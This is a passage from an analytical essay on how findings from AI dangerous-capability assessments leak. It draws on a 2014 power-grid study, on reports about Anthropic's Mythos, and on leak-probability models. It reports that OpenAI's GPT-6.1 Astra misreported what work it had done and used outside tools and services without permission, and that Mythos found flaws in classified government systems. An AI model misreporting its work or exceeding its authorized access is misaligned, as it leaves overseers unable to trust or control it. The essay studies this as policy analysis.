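Lawyers meanwhile argued about who could decide whether to classify the study. FERC's lawyers concluded that FERC had no power to classify anything and that no rule directly stopped the Energy Department from classifying FERC's work. Wellinghoff wrote that he did not want anything classified unless FERC was fully consulted. Late in October, a senior FERC official recorded that the department had agreed to hold off on classification "for the foreseeable future". The inspector general could not find out who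 had agreed to this.

In February 2014 reporters requested the study under FOIA. FERC, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security discussed on a conference call whether to classify it and decided against it, partly because so many people had already seen the material. An Energy Department lawyer wrote that the decision clearly belonged to the department, while a senior official there wrote that it was technically FERC's. FERC refused the requests under exemptions for internal government documents and law enforcement, although one of its attorneys noted that the Justice Department had not endorsed its use of the law enforcement exemption.

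### What the newspaper printed

On 12 March 2014 Rebecca Smith reported in the Wall Street Journal that saboteurs could black out the country from coast to coast by knocking out nine of its 55,000 substations on a very hot summer day. The nine were spread across three largely separate grids, with four in the East, three in the West and two in Texas. The newspaper did not name the 30 critical substations FERC had studied.

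The most alarming version of the finding came from a June 2013 memo that Smith had also seen. It claimed that destroying nine substations "and a transformer manufacturer" would shut down the entire grid for at least 18 months. FERC's director of external affairs had written the memo to help Wellinghoff simplify the analysis for senior officials. Smith reported that some federal officials thought the study's conclusions might overstate the danger.

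Wellinghoff had left FERC in November 2013. His successor, LaFleur (2014), in *Testimony of Cheryl A. LaFleur*, told senators that publishing the details was "highly irresponsible", though she approved of the decision not to name the substations. Senator Lisa Murkowski objected that the article gave the regions and the number of sites, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Sen. Murkowski Calls for DOE IG to Examine Disclosure*. The equivalent for the invented Heron assessment would be publishing the headline finding and a rough breakdown but withholding the details that an attacker could use most directly.

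The inspector general did not identify who gave the newspaper the memo. Wellinghoff acknowledged discussing the weaknesses in general terms with at least one journalist but denied releasing specifics.

Five days before the article appeared, FERC had ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the industry's reliability standards, to draft rules for physically protecting critical sites. LaFleur said FERC had also used its modeling to advise owners on specific improvements. Some of the corrective work Wellinghoff wanted had therefore begun before the public heard about the nine substations.

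### Warning the companies or classifying the study

Wellinghoff told investigators that he would not have wanted the study classified because FERC could not have shared it with the industry. Specialists at FERC, the Energy Department and Homeland Security had the same fear and thought sharing the study mattered more than the extra protection of classification. FERC's lawyers added that many utility officials would need security clearances. Even LaFleur, who wanted the details kept out of the press, said designating information as secure made it difficult to work side by side with the industry, according to Morning Consult's *FERC Meeting* (2014).

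The inspector general agreed that utilities needed the warning but replied that the government already had a program for sharing classified information with companies. The program included sharing agreements and help with clearances. LaFleur's testimony gives this reply some support, because FERC had already helped arrange classified briefings on cyber threats for grid owners.

Clearances would not have solved the problem. They take time, and an executive who hears a secret at a briefing still has to tell an engineer what to build and where. FERC could have reduced the problem by dividing up the study. A utility needs to know that its own substation is critical, but it has little need to know which others are. FERC could have used the generic simulations that Wellinghoff rejected to show the whole industry why the matter was urgent, then given each owner its own results in private.

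His staff's use of public sources gave Wellinghoff another reason to think the study was unclassified. The inspector general answered that public facts can be classified when they are combined. Unlike the Nth Country bomb design, which was automatically secret, the grid study required someone to decide whether it was classified.

### The reversal

On 9 April 2014, four weeks after the article, Friedman sent FERC an urgent alert (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information*, 2014). Energy Department specialists had confirmed that at least one presentation "should have been classified" when staff created it. Friedman recommended that FERC find every copy and disconnect any equipment that held the material, including copiers.

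FERC moved the material to a restricted room but waited three months before asking for a formal decision. On 11 August the Energy Department decided the study was unclassified. FERC had supplied more information in the meantime, and a senior classification official said both specialists behind the alert now agreed. Homeland Security had no authority over FERC's documents but said it would have treated such a study as sensitive but unclassified. It advised FERC to keep giving access only to the relevant utilities and federal offices.

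The Energy Department based its decision partly on the study's assumptions. The simulations had the targeted power stations running at peak capacity, every relevant safety system failing, and nobody able to restore the lost substations. The classification officials called these assumptions "highly unlikely". Even if all of them held, the officials wrote, the grid would break up into "islands of power" rather than go completely dark. They did not expect the loss of the substations to damage national security.

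If the officials were right, the newspaper's headline finding was badly overstated. Smith's opening sentence included the hot summer day but left out the failed safety systems and the lack of repairs, the assumptions that would have changed a reader's view most.

FERC had also described the study differently to different people. In 2013 its staff and chairman used it to persuade utilities and officials that the grid had serious security gaps, and some staff said the presentations showed potentially devastating effects. When FERC asked for the classification decision in 2014, it called the scenarios "hypothetical" and said they were based on public documents. The inspector general concluded that, intentionally or not, FERC had discredited its own results.

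FERC's two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, because a worst case can be improbable and still worth preparing for. But FERC had reason to stress the danger when it wanted utilities to spend money and to play it down when investigators were asking whether it had mishandled secrets. A classification official who hears only from the agency that wrote an assessment may therefore get a slanted view of how sensitive the assessment is.

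A finding is less sensitive if it is false, since an attacker gains less from a plan that would not work. But a study whose main claim is false can still contain details that would help an attacker. A list of substations whose loss would black out one large region would be useful even if the rest of the country kept its power, so Homeland Security's advice to restrict the study was reasonable.

The August decision also did not end the argument over accuracy. Smith had cited experts who said that widely used industry simulations gave similar results. In February 2015 Wellinghoff told Kuckro that he still believed attacks on a few substations could bring down the grid. Outsiders could not settle the disagreement without seeing the study.

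### The protection Congress added in 2015

People who disclose classified information without permission can face a range of sanctions. The inspector general confirmed that there was apparently no penalty for disclosing information that was only sensitive if the person had left the federal government or had never worked for it. Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (2014) reports that FERC advised former employees after the leak to guard any sensitive material they still had, but the agency had little power to enforce this.

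FERC ran into the same gap a year later. In March 2015 Wellinghoff, by then a private lawyer, showed part of a video from a FERC investigation at a conference. He maintained that the video was public, but the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations of Improper Disclosure* (2015) found that it was not. The review also found that the guidance he received when he left FERC relied on rules that applied only to current employees.

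Congress created a stronger protection in the Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act of December 2015. The law lets FERC or the energy secretary designate unclassified material as "critical electric infrastructure information". Designated material is exempt from disclosure under FOIA, and state and local authorities may not release it under their own openness laws. LaFleur had repeatedly asked for a FOIA exemption because she thought the existing ones left some risk of disclosure.

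The Act also limits secrecy. A designation lasts at most five years unless officials renew it, and they must remove it once the information could no longer help someone damage the grid. Under FERC's *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016), though, information stays nonpublic after a designation lapses until an official decides otherwise. Officials must separate protected passages from the rest of a document where feasible, and they cannot use the designation to withhold anything from Congress. A judge can examine the material privately to decide whether it deserves protection.

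Congress also told FERC to make voluntary sharing with grid owners easier, and it barred lawsuits against people for sharing or receiving information under the Act. It told the energy secretary to speed up security clearances for key industry staff where feasible. FERC can therefore send a utility an unclassified warning and still refuse to give it to a newspaper.

The sanctions are narrower, since Congress required them only for commissioners, employees and agents of FERC or the Energy Department who knowingly and willfully disclose protected information. FERC's employees and agents can lose their jobs or face referral for prosecution, and FERC can refer its commissioners to the inspector general. FERC noted that the Act did not require sanctions for outside recipients, who face at most civil penalties under their nondisclosure agreements. Industry groups wanted fines of up to $1 million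 per violation per day, but FERC declined to specify any.

Those industry groups also reminded FERC that Congress had acted after what many people considered an improper disclosure by a former commissioner. To prevent disclosures by former officials, FERC relied mainly on an exit form on which they certify that they are not unlawfully removing records. The form does little to stop them from disclosing what they remember, and it does not bind reporters.

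### Comparison with AI assessments

A government that received the Heron assessment would face some of the problems FERC did. Hospitals and software makers would need warnings, as utilities did. The main finding would depend on Alder's test set-up, as FERC's depended on its assumptions. Responsibility could be unclear, because both CAISI and the NSA have a role. The agencies would do well to settle who decides on classification before the first briefing, because more than a hundred people had signed agreements to see the grid study by the time officials seriously discussed classifying it.

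The comparison is weaker for checking and repair. Outsiders can test Heron once it is on sale, but nobody can safely switch off nine major substations to check the study's findings. A map of critical substations can also stay useful to an attacker for years, because the sites do not move and only a handful of American factories build transformers. Software makers can often repair a flaw much faster.

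FERC also had more power over the grid than CAISI has over AI companies, because it could order the industry's standards body to write mandatory rules, while CAISI works through voluntary agreements. The 2015 protection covers only energy infrastructure, which includes gas pipelines as well as the power grid. If Alder's testers found a flaw in a power company's control system, FERC or the energy secretary could probably designate those pages of the assessment as protected once a federal agency had them. But the law would almost certainly not cover the finding that Heron can break into a typical company's network.

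## How have findings about AI models got out?

The grid finding reached the public through a memo that a reporter had seen. A senator revealed one of the most alarming findings about an AI model in a sentence at a public hearing, without releasing any document. Others came out through a badly configured website and interviews with company staff. Nearly all of these disclosures revealed a headline finding with little or no technical detail.

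### Mythos and the classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that in tests, Claude Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Anthropic, which developed Mythos, had restricted the model to selected organizations because of its hacking ability.

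On 23 June an official who insisted on anonymity gave a narrower account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The tests took place through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for using Mythos to secure important software.

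| | Warner, 11 June | Anonymous official, 23 June |
|---|---|---|
| What Mythos did | "Broke into" systems | Identified vulnerabilities in systems |
| Which systems | "Almost all" classified ones | Highly sensitive and secure government ones, with no number or share |
| What took hours | Breaking in | Finding the vulnerabilities, though not necessarily exploiting them |
| Origin of the account | A conversation with Rudd | Unknown |

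To break in through a vulnerability, an attacker also needs working attack code and a way past any other defenses. In the invented Heron assessment, the model found nine vulnerabilities but produced working attack code for four. Someone who summarized that result as nine break-ins would have claimed more than twice as many as the model had working code for.

The official did not quite contradict Warner, saying only that finding flaws quickly did not imply breaking in quickly. Mythos may still have exploited some of the flaws later, or even within hours. Rudd may have spoken loosely, Warner may have shortened what he heard, or the official may have wanted to calm people. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the test results.

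Both accounts also leave out the conditions of the test. Governments normally keep classified networks apart from the internet, so the testers presumably gave Mythos access from inside the networks or a copy of the networks' software. Either would make its task much easier than an outside attacker's. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". This was an inference, but Joshi also said that printing the quotation without caveats had been a mistake.

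#### What changed in the retelling

Joshi's remarks appear in Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, which traced how Warner's words spread. The Economist had quoted Warner accurately, but over the following weekend social media users turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach", although the NSA had confirmed nothing and no outsider had broken in.

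News sites made smaller mistakes. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* wrongly placed the remark at an Intelligence Committee hearing, probably because The Economist had identified Warner by his position on that committee. Tom's Hardware reported that the systems belonged to the NSA, but Warner had said "our classified systems", which could mean the whole government's. It also presented the remark as Rudd's own words, though it was Warner's account of what Rudd had told him.

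Most retellings also left out why Warner brought up the test. He was arguing that the government should require testing before release, which Executive Order 14409 had left voluntary nine days earlier. The blog Virtual Uncle printed a longer quotation, in which Warner thanked God that the developer was Anthropic and warned against relying on voluntary testing under "a less ethical CEO". His argument gave him a reason to choose the most striking version of the finding. That version may still be true, but readers who knew his purpose might have asked for the details sooner.

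Warner spoke in public, so anyone could check his exact words or the name of the committee, but nobody outside the government could check what happened in the test. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news outlets, told Straight Arrow that corrections often fail to reach the people who believed the original claim. In 1957, the columnist Krock's correction of his error about the Gaither Report also failed to reach people who had believed it.

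#### How much an adversary could learn

Neither Warner nor the official named a system or described a flaw. A foreign intelligence service could still learn from Warner's sentence that an AI model could quickly find weaknesses in American classified networks, and that a similar model might be worth trying on them. It would also learn that the Americans were looking for those weaknesses and presumably repairing them.

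Attackers may have learned less from the news about Mythos itself. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the administration in a letter that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them regularly used other models for security work. If they were right, capable attackers already knew that AI could help them, and the new information was mainly about the state of the government's networks.

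The letter asked the administration to lift an order issued on 12 June, the day after Warner spoke. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Tom's Hardware suggested in its headline that the test on classified systems helped explain the ban. The government had raised a potential security issue with Anthropic, but the Associated Press did not connect that issue to the test, and the closeness of the dates is weak evidence of a link.

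Officials also told Bloomberg that the NSA was testing Mythos on Microsoft software. According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the model's speed and efficiency had impressed the agency. The officials did not say which bugs Mythos had found or whether the NSA already knew about them. They had again disclosed a headline finding rather than an assessment's raw outputs, which would include a list of bugs. Naming Microsoft gave attackers little help because they already had good reason to study its products.

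### The Mythos draft

A finding about Anthropic's Mythos model got out before the company announced the model. On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that a draft blog post about Mythos had been in a publicly searchable data store (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*).

In the draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company expected a wave of similar models that could exploit vulnerabilities much faster than defenders could respond. It also claimed that the model scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic planned to give early access to organizations that could use the model to strengthen their software, giving them a head start on attackers.

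The draft therefore contained a main finding and a release plan. The passages Nolan quoted included no scores and described no test items or software flaws.

Nolan explained the cause in a second article, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026). Anthropic kept its website material, including unpublished drafts, in a central store. The publishing software made every uploaded file public unless an employee marked it as private. Anyone who knew how to send the right request could retrieve a file without logging in, even if no page on the website linked to it.

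Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the material separately. Pauwels, who reviewed it at Fortune's request, counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Many were old banners and logos, but one file's title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and another file described a private retreat for European chief executives. This was an accidental exposure rather than a breach, since nobody had to break in to see the files.

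Anthropic closed public access after Fortune told it about the problem. The company blamed "human error" in setting up the publishing software and said its own AI tools had played no part. It described the files as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. This was a fair description of what outsiders could reach, since the model itself was not in the store, but the draft revealed what Anthropic thought the model could do. The company also confirmed that it was testing a model it considered "a step change".

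Copies of the draft reportedly appeared online the next day, so closing the store did not make the finding secret again. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) described two versions that were identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other called it Capybara. Anthropic seems not to have settled on a name, which supports its claim that the files were drafts.

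The exposure mainly deprived Anthropic of control over timing. Twelve days after Fortune's report, the company chose to disclose much more, including the scale of Mythos's abilities, which the exposed passages had not conveyed. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who led the company's team for testing dangerous abilities, said Mythos could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and write the code to exploit them. By comparison, Opus 4.6 had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

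Accidental exposures can also release technical detail. On 31 March Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that Anthropic had accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The code was part of a product, not an assessment, but it was far more detailed than anything in the Mythos draft. Nolan also noted that AI coding tools make such files easier to find because they can scan a whole store for patterns in the file names.

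### Reports of internal tests at OpenAI

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Researchers at the company had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview.

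Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. These findings concern the model's own behavior rather than the help it could give an attacker, so they would not count as a dangerous-capability assessment. But they came from the kind of pre-release testing that also produces such assessments.

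Someone may have leaked the decision to the newspaper, but Jain described the findings on the record and OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. The public got the main findings without scores or examples of test tasks, so readers couldn't tell how often the model misreported its work.

Press reports again made the finding sound worse as it spread. Zeff had reported "higher levels of deception" than in the predecessor. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, dropped the comparison and wrote of what the company viewed as "high levels of deception". Gangwar (2026) went further with the headline *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Jain's own statement to the Washington Post was much milder. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and telling users what work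 it had done.

Readers could also have confused the model with others, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in ways the company did not intend. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) noted that the reports did not establish that GPT-6.1 Astra was involved.

OpenAI had handled an earlier finding differently. In August it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI authorized the disclosure of this headline finding and included the uncertainty in it, so a reporter could not easily leave it out. The wording was still vague, because it could mean either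 that the model came close to the threshold or that the tests were inconclusive. IANS reported that in September OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capability.

#### The 2023 staff letter

The evidence for an older story about OpenAI is much weaker. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters attributed this to two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

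The letter reportedly concerned a project called Q* ("Q-Star"). Some people at the time saw Q* as a step toward artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most economically valuable work better than humans. The story revealed at most this headline finding, without test results that would let readers judge how capable the system was or why it might be dangerous.

The newsletter Platformer soon challenged the central claim, reporting that the board had never received a letter about Q*. The Australian magazine Information Age noted this in its account. Both stories could be true if researchers wrote a letter that never reached the board, but such a letter could hardly have influenced the board's decision. Because the reports conflict, it is uncertain whether the board received any such warning.

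Reuters' sources described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances behind the board's dismissal of Altman, which included concern about selling new technology before understanding its consequences (The Japan Times, 2023). The letter is therefore not an established case of a leaked capability finding. Warner's remark is better evidence that a real test took place, because he made it publicly and a second official later described the testing.

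### Complete government assessments

None of these disclosures gave the public a complete government assessment of an AI model, with its scores, methods and raw outputs. The Mythos draft was a company's announcement, and Warner and the anonymous official passed on only a few facts about a government test. A complete assessment may still have leaked or been stolen in some other case.

The closest case to a breach involved a model rather than a document. In April 2026, unauthorized users gained access to Mythos through an outside contractor, according to OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents. Such access could be more useful to attackers than an assessment, because they could use the model to look for software flaws themselves. Without the testers' elicitation methods, though, they might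 get less out of the model than the testers did.

None of these cases involved the leak of a complete assessment. Governments may protect the documents well, or there may have been few chances to leak one, because governments have been testing advanced AI models for only a few years and give the full results to a limited number of people. As with the military assessments, nobody outside government can work out a rate of leaks.

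Theft is especially hard to rule out. A foreign intelligence service that copied an assessment would have good reason to keep quiet, and the agency that lost it might not notice, or might classify the theft. The public learned which American weapons designs hackers had compromised only because an insider gave the government's list to a newspaper in 2013.

A news story can also contain much less than the reporter knows. The Wall Street Journal chose not to name the critical substations in 2014, and a newspaper with a full AI assessment might likewise print the main finding but leave out the flaws and the ways around a model's safeguards. If the press reports only the main finding, the source may have known nothing more, or the reporter may have held back the rest.

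## Why are such findings hard to keep secret?

A single person can leak an assessment's main finding by repeating it to a newspaper, so the risk grows with every official, executive or adviser who hears it. Even if nobody talks, outsiders may guess the finding from what a company or government does next, reach it by testing the model themselves, or steal the file.

### The number of people who know

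Suppose N people know a finding, and each has the same small chance p of leaking it each year. If they decide independently, the probability that all stay silent for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt), so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt). If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a leak within a year is about 5% for 50 people and 86% for 2,000.

Time matters as much as headcount, because the formula multiplies the two. Groups also tend to grow. If 50 people learn of the finding about Heron, the invented model, in the first year and officials brief another 50 every year after that, the chance of a leak within five years is 53%, compared with 22% if only the first 50 ever knew. People who change jobs still count, since they remember what they heard.

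The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate p from real secrets, to check whether thousands of people could have hidden something like a faked Moon landing. He used three American scandals that insiders exposed. The first was the NSA's PRISM surveillance program, which lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI, which came out six years after the bureau had reason to know about it.

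For each scandal, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and worked backwards to p. He got about 4 in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee and 2.45 in 10,000 for the FBI. Putting his highest and lowest values into the simple formula above gives much smaller risks than 1 in 1,000 does:

| Yearly chance that one person leaks | 50 people, 1 year | 50 people, 5 years | 2,000 people, 1 year | 2,000 people, 5 years |
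|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (illustration) | 5% | 22% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 2.45 in 10,000 (FBI forensics) | 1.2% | 6% | 39% | 91% |
| 4.09 in 1,000,000 (PRISM) | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 4% |

Grimes's low values of p depend heavily on how many people he counted. For PRISM he used the agency's entire staff of 30,000, although he thought far fewer knew about the program. If only 300 did, the same calculation gives about 4 in 10,000, a hundred times his figure. He overcounted on purpose to make p as favorable to conspirators as possible. His choice of cases may have pushed p in the other direction, since all three secrets came out and including secrets that never did would lower it. The size of this error is harder to estimate. Grimes acknowledged the possible bias but thought his overcounting outweighed it.

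His formula also differs from the simple one because it uses the chance that at least one person leaks in a year as the average number of leaks per year. That average can never exceed one, so his formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know. For 2,000 people who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, his formula gives 58% and the simple one gives 86%. The two nearly agree when the risk is small.

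Five weeks later, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a separate mistake. In the original paper, the chance that a secret had come out could fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. The corrected formula adds up the risk year by year as the group changes. His conclusions for groups of constant size did not change.

#### Do people leak independently?

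Both formulas treat each person's decision to leak as independent of everyone else's. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that the risk tomorrow does not depend on what has happened so far. But officials read the same alarming findings in the same week and argue about the same policy decision, so they are likely to be tempted to leak at the same time.

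Differences between findings can greatly change the chance of a leak. Suppose that nine findings in ten are so dull that nobody would leak them, while each person has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking the tenth, contentious one within a year. The average chance per person is then 1 in 1,000. If every finding carried that average risk, a group of 2,000 would have an 86% chance of leaking a given finding within a year. With the uneven risk, the chance for a finding picked at random is about 10%, because the group almost certainly leaks the contentious one and never leaks the others. For 50 people the chance barely changes, from 5% to 4%. Applying the average to every finding therefore overstates the risk of a large group leaking an ordinary finding and understates the risk for a contentious one. An assessment concluding that a model can break into company networks is probably one of the contentious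 ones.

The risk of a leak also depends on who knows the findings. Pozen, a law professor at Columbia University, writes in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that reporters and government insiders consistently say leaking is far more common among leaders than among career staff. He explains that senior officials deal with reporters routinely and have more to gain from doing so. If he is right, taking 30 engineers off a distribution list of 50 might hardly reduce the risk, since the people most likely to talk would still be on it.

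Group size can also affect p. Investigators can find a leaker among six people much more easily than among 2,000, so each member of a small group has more reason to keep quiet, which makes the group safer than the formula predicts.

### Why officials talk

Stephen Hess, who studied the American government's dealings with the press, sorted leaks by motive in a 1984 book. In his scheme, which Pozen summarizes, an official may leak to feel important (the ego leak), to earn a reporter's goodwill, or to settle a grudge (the animus leak). A policy leak is meant to help or hurt a plan. An official who wanted mandatory testing of AI models could leak Heron's headline finding, and an opponent could leak doubts about how Heron's developer, Alder, ran the tests. Officials use a trial balloon to test how Congress or the public would react to a proposal, such as a ban on selling Heron abroad. A whistleblower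 reveals what he considers an abuse, perhaps that an agency saw the finding and did nothing. Of these types, only whistleblowing usually comes from career staff.

Hess guessed that ego was the most common motive for leaking. Former officials and academics give more weight to policy, perhaps partly because people prefer to remember their own leaks as being about policy. Pozen adds the counter-leak, which disputes an earlier disclosure. The anonymous official who gave a milder account of the Mythos test than Senator Warner did may have been counter-leaking, but could also have had permission to speak.

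The best evidence on how many officials leak dates from the mid-1980s, when Harvard's Kennedy School surveyed hundreds of current and former senior officials, nearly all from the executive branch. About half replied, and 42% of those said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak information to the press. The researchers thought the true figure was higher. Officials most often said they leaked to counter false or misleading information. The researchers did not ask about classified information, so some respondents may have leaked only less sensitive information, such as details of a budget dispute.

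The survey allows a very rough check on p. If the respondents had served five years on average, which is a guess, 42% corresponds to a yearly chance of about 10% that an official leaks something. An official who knew 100 newsworthy secrets and was equally likely to leak any of them would then have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a particular one that year. That is far above Grimes's lowest estimate. The difference is plausible because most of his conspirators were hiding something that could ruin them, while an official did nothing wrong by reading the Heron assessment.

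#### Pozen's argument that governments tolerate leaks

American law threatens leakers with severe punishment, but the government punishes few of them. Pozen thinks officials could stop many more leaks if they wanted to, but hold back because leaks are useful to them. The usual explanations are that investigators cannot find the source or that a trial would reveal more secrets, and he agrees that these difficulties are real.

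Unauthorized leaks benefit the administration by providing cover for "plants", which are disclosures it has authorized but does not want its name on. If the government caught every unauthorized leaker, readers would know that any remaining anonymous story came from the administration itself. Leaks also reassure Congress and the press that a president cannot hide everything, which makes it easier for them to accept a great deal of secrecy. Pozen argues that many disclosures are "pleaks", which fall between a leak and a plant because the senior official making them has only implied permission or assumes it.

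Sagar (2013), a political scientist, replied that legal and technological obstacles are easy to underestimate, and that strong public feeling also deters elected leaders from cracking down. On this view, the government tolerates leaks mainly because it has little choice. If leakers became easier to catch, Sagar's account implies that prosecutions would rise, while Pozen's implies that officials would go on sparing the leaks that help them.

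### How rarely leakers face charges

When an American agency thinks someone has leaked classified information, it can send the Justice Department a "crimes report", usually called a referral. Agencies sent an average of 39 a year under President Obama, 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), a research group that tracks government secrecy. The number fell to 71 in 2019, according to The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021). The Justice Department counted 55 for 2020, which appears to be the latest yearly total it has released.

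Referral counts depend on how readily agencies complain as well as on how much people leak, so the peak in 2017 does not mean that leaks tripled. The CIA sent 75 of that year's referrals, and most of its referrals under its new director, Mike Pompeo, concerned leaks that had allegedly happened under Obama. David Laufman, who supervised the Justice Department's leak investigations until early 2018, told The Intercept that a higher share of the referrals seemed too weak to justify opening an investigation. Agencies under pressure to look tough had evidently lowered their standards. The counts also omit every leak that an agency chooses not to report. A Senate committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers during the first half of 1986.

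Few leak referrals to the Justice Department lead to charges. Between 2005 and 2009 the department opened an investigation into about one in seven. Pozen estimated that fewer than 0.3% of known leaks had ended in an indictment, and counted roughly a dozen prosecutions in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917. Eight of those came under Obama. By September 2024 the Obama and Trump administrations had charged more press sources under the Act than all earlier administrations combined, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech.

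The Trump administration has pursued leakers even harder in 2026. In July the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a joint task force with the Justice Department to prosecute leaks to the media (The News International's *Pentagon and DoJ launch joint taskforce to prosecute press leaks* (2026)). That month investigators asked White House officials to hand over their phones to help find out who had revealed security weaknesses in a presidential aircraft, according to CNN's *White House officials asked to turn over phones* (2026). In October prosecutors charged James Comey, the former FBI director, over an alleged leak to the New York Times ten years earlier. His lawyers say he is innocent, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026).

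Another October case shows how investigators now trace leaks. The FBI accuses a CIA contractor of passing classified information to a journalist he was dating. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) describes the evidence. Database logs allegedly recorded him opening five reports unrelated to his job. No more than six people had viewed the journalist's newsletter from the government building, and investigators identified only him as having opened all five reports and all five matching articles. He has been charged but not convicted.

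The rise in prosecutions partly supports Sagar, because agencies brought more cases once computers recorded who opened and printed what. The treatment of senior officials fits Pozen better. James Cartwright, a retired general, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about disclosures to journalists, and Obama pardoned him before sentencing. The Justice Department never indicted an Obama appointee who gave classified material to the makers of a flattering film about the hunt for Osama bin Laden. Comey is a more senior target than most, but Trump had dismissed him in 2017, so his case is weak evidence of how the administration treats its own people when they leak.

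Prosecution can also confirm that a leak was accurate. Before opening an investigation, the Justice Department asks the agency whether the published information is true and could be declassified for a trial. The Intercept pointed out that an investigation can therefore indirectly confirm a story. A government that tried someone for leaking Heron's headline finding would publicly confirm the finding.

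### A finding short enough to remember

One official can repeat Heron's main finding from memory, and another can confirm it with one word. Pozen observes that senior officials don't need documents to be believed, because reporters already consider them credible and newsworthy. By contrast, people who hand over thousands of pages tend to be junior and deeply disaffected.

Spoken leaks are harder to trace and may be harder to prosecute. A computer can record who opened the assessment, but not who was told about it in conversation. In 2006 a federal court suggested that prosecutors might face a heavier burden when someone leaked information orally rather than in a document. One difficulty is that a listener may not be able to tell whether what he hears is classified, because speech doesn't carry the markings a classified document does.

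Nobody could recite Heron's raw outputs or Alder's full set-up from memory, and a garbled version of the attack code would not work, so the length of those layers gives them some protection that the headline lacks. Unlike most of the other layers, the weaknesses in Heron's safeguards are both dangerous and short, so they have less of this protection. A person could memorize three ways of wording a request about as easily as the headline.

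### What actions give away

A government or company can also reveal a finding by acting on it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. Soviet spies were also reporting on the Western work, so it is unclear how much the letter mattered.

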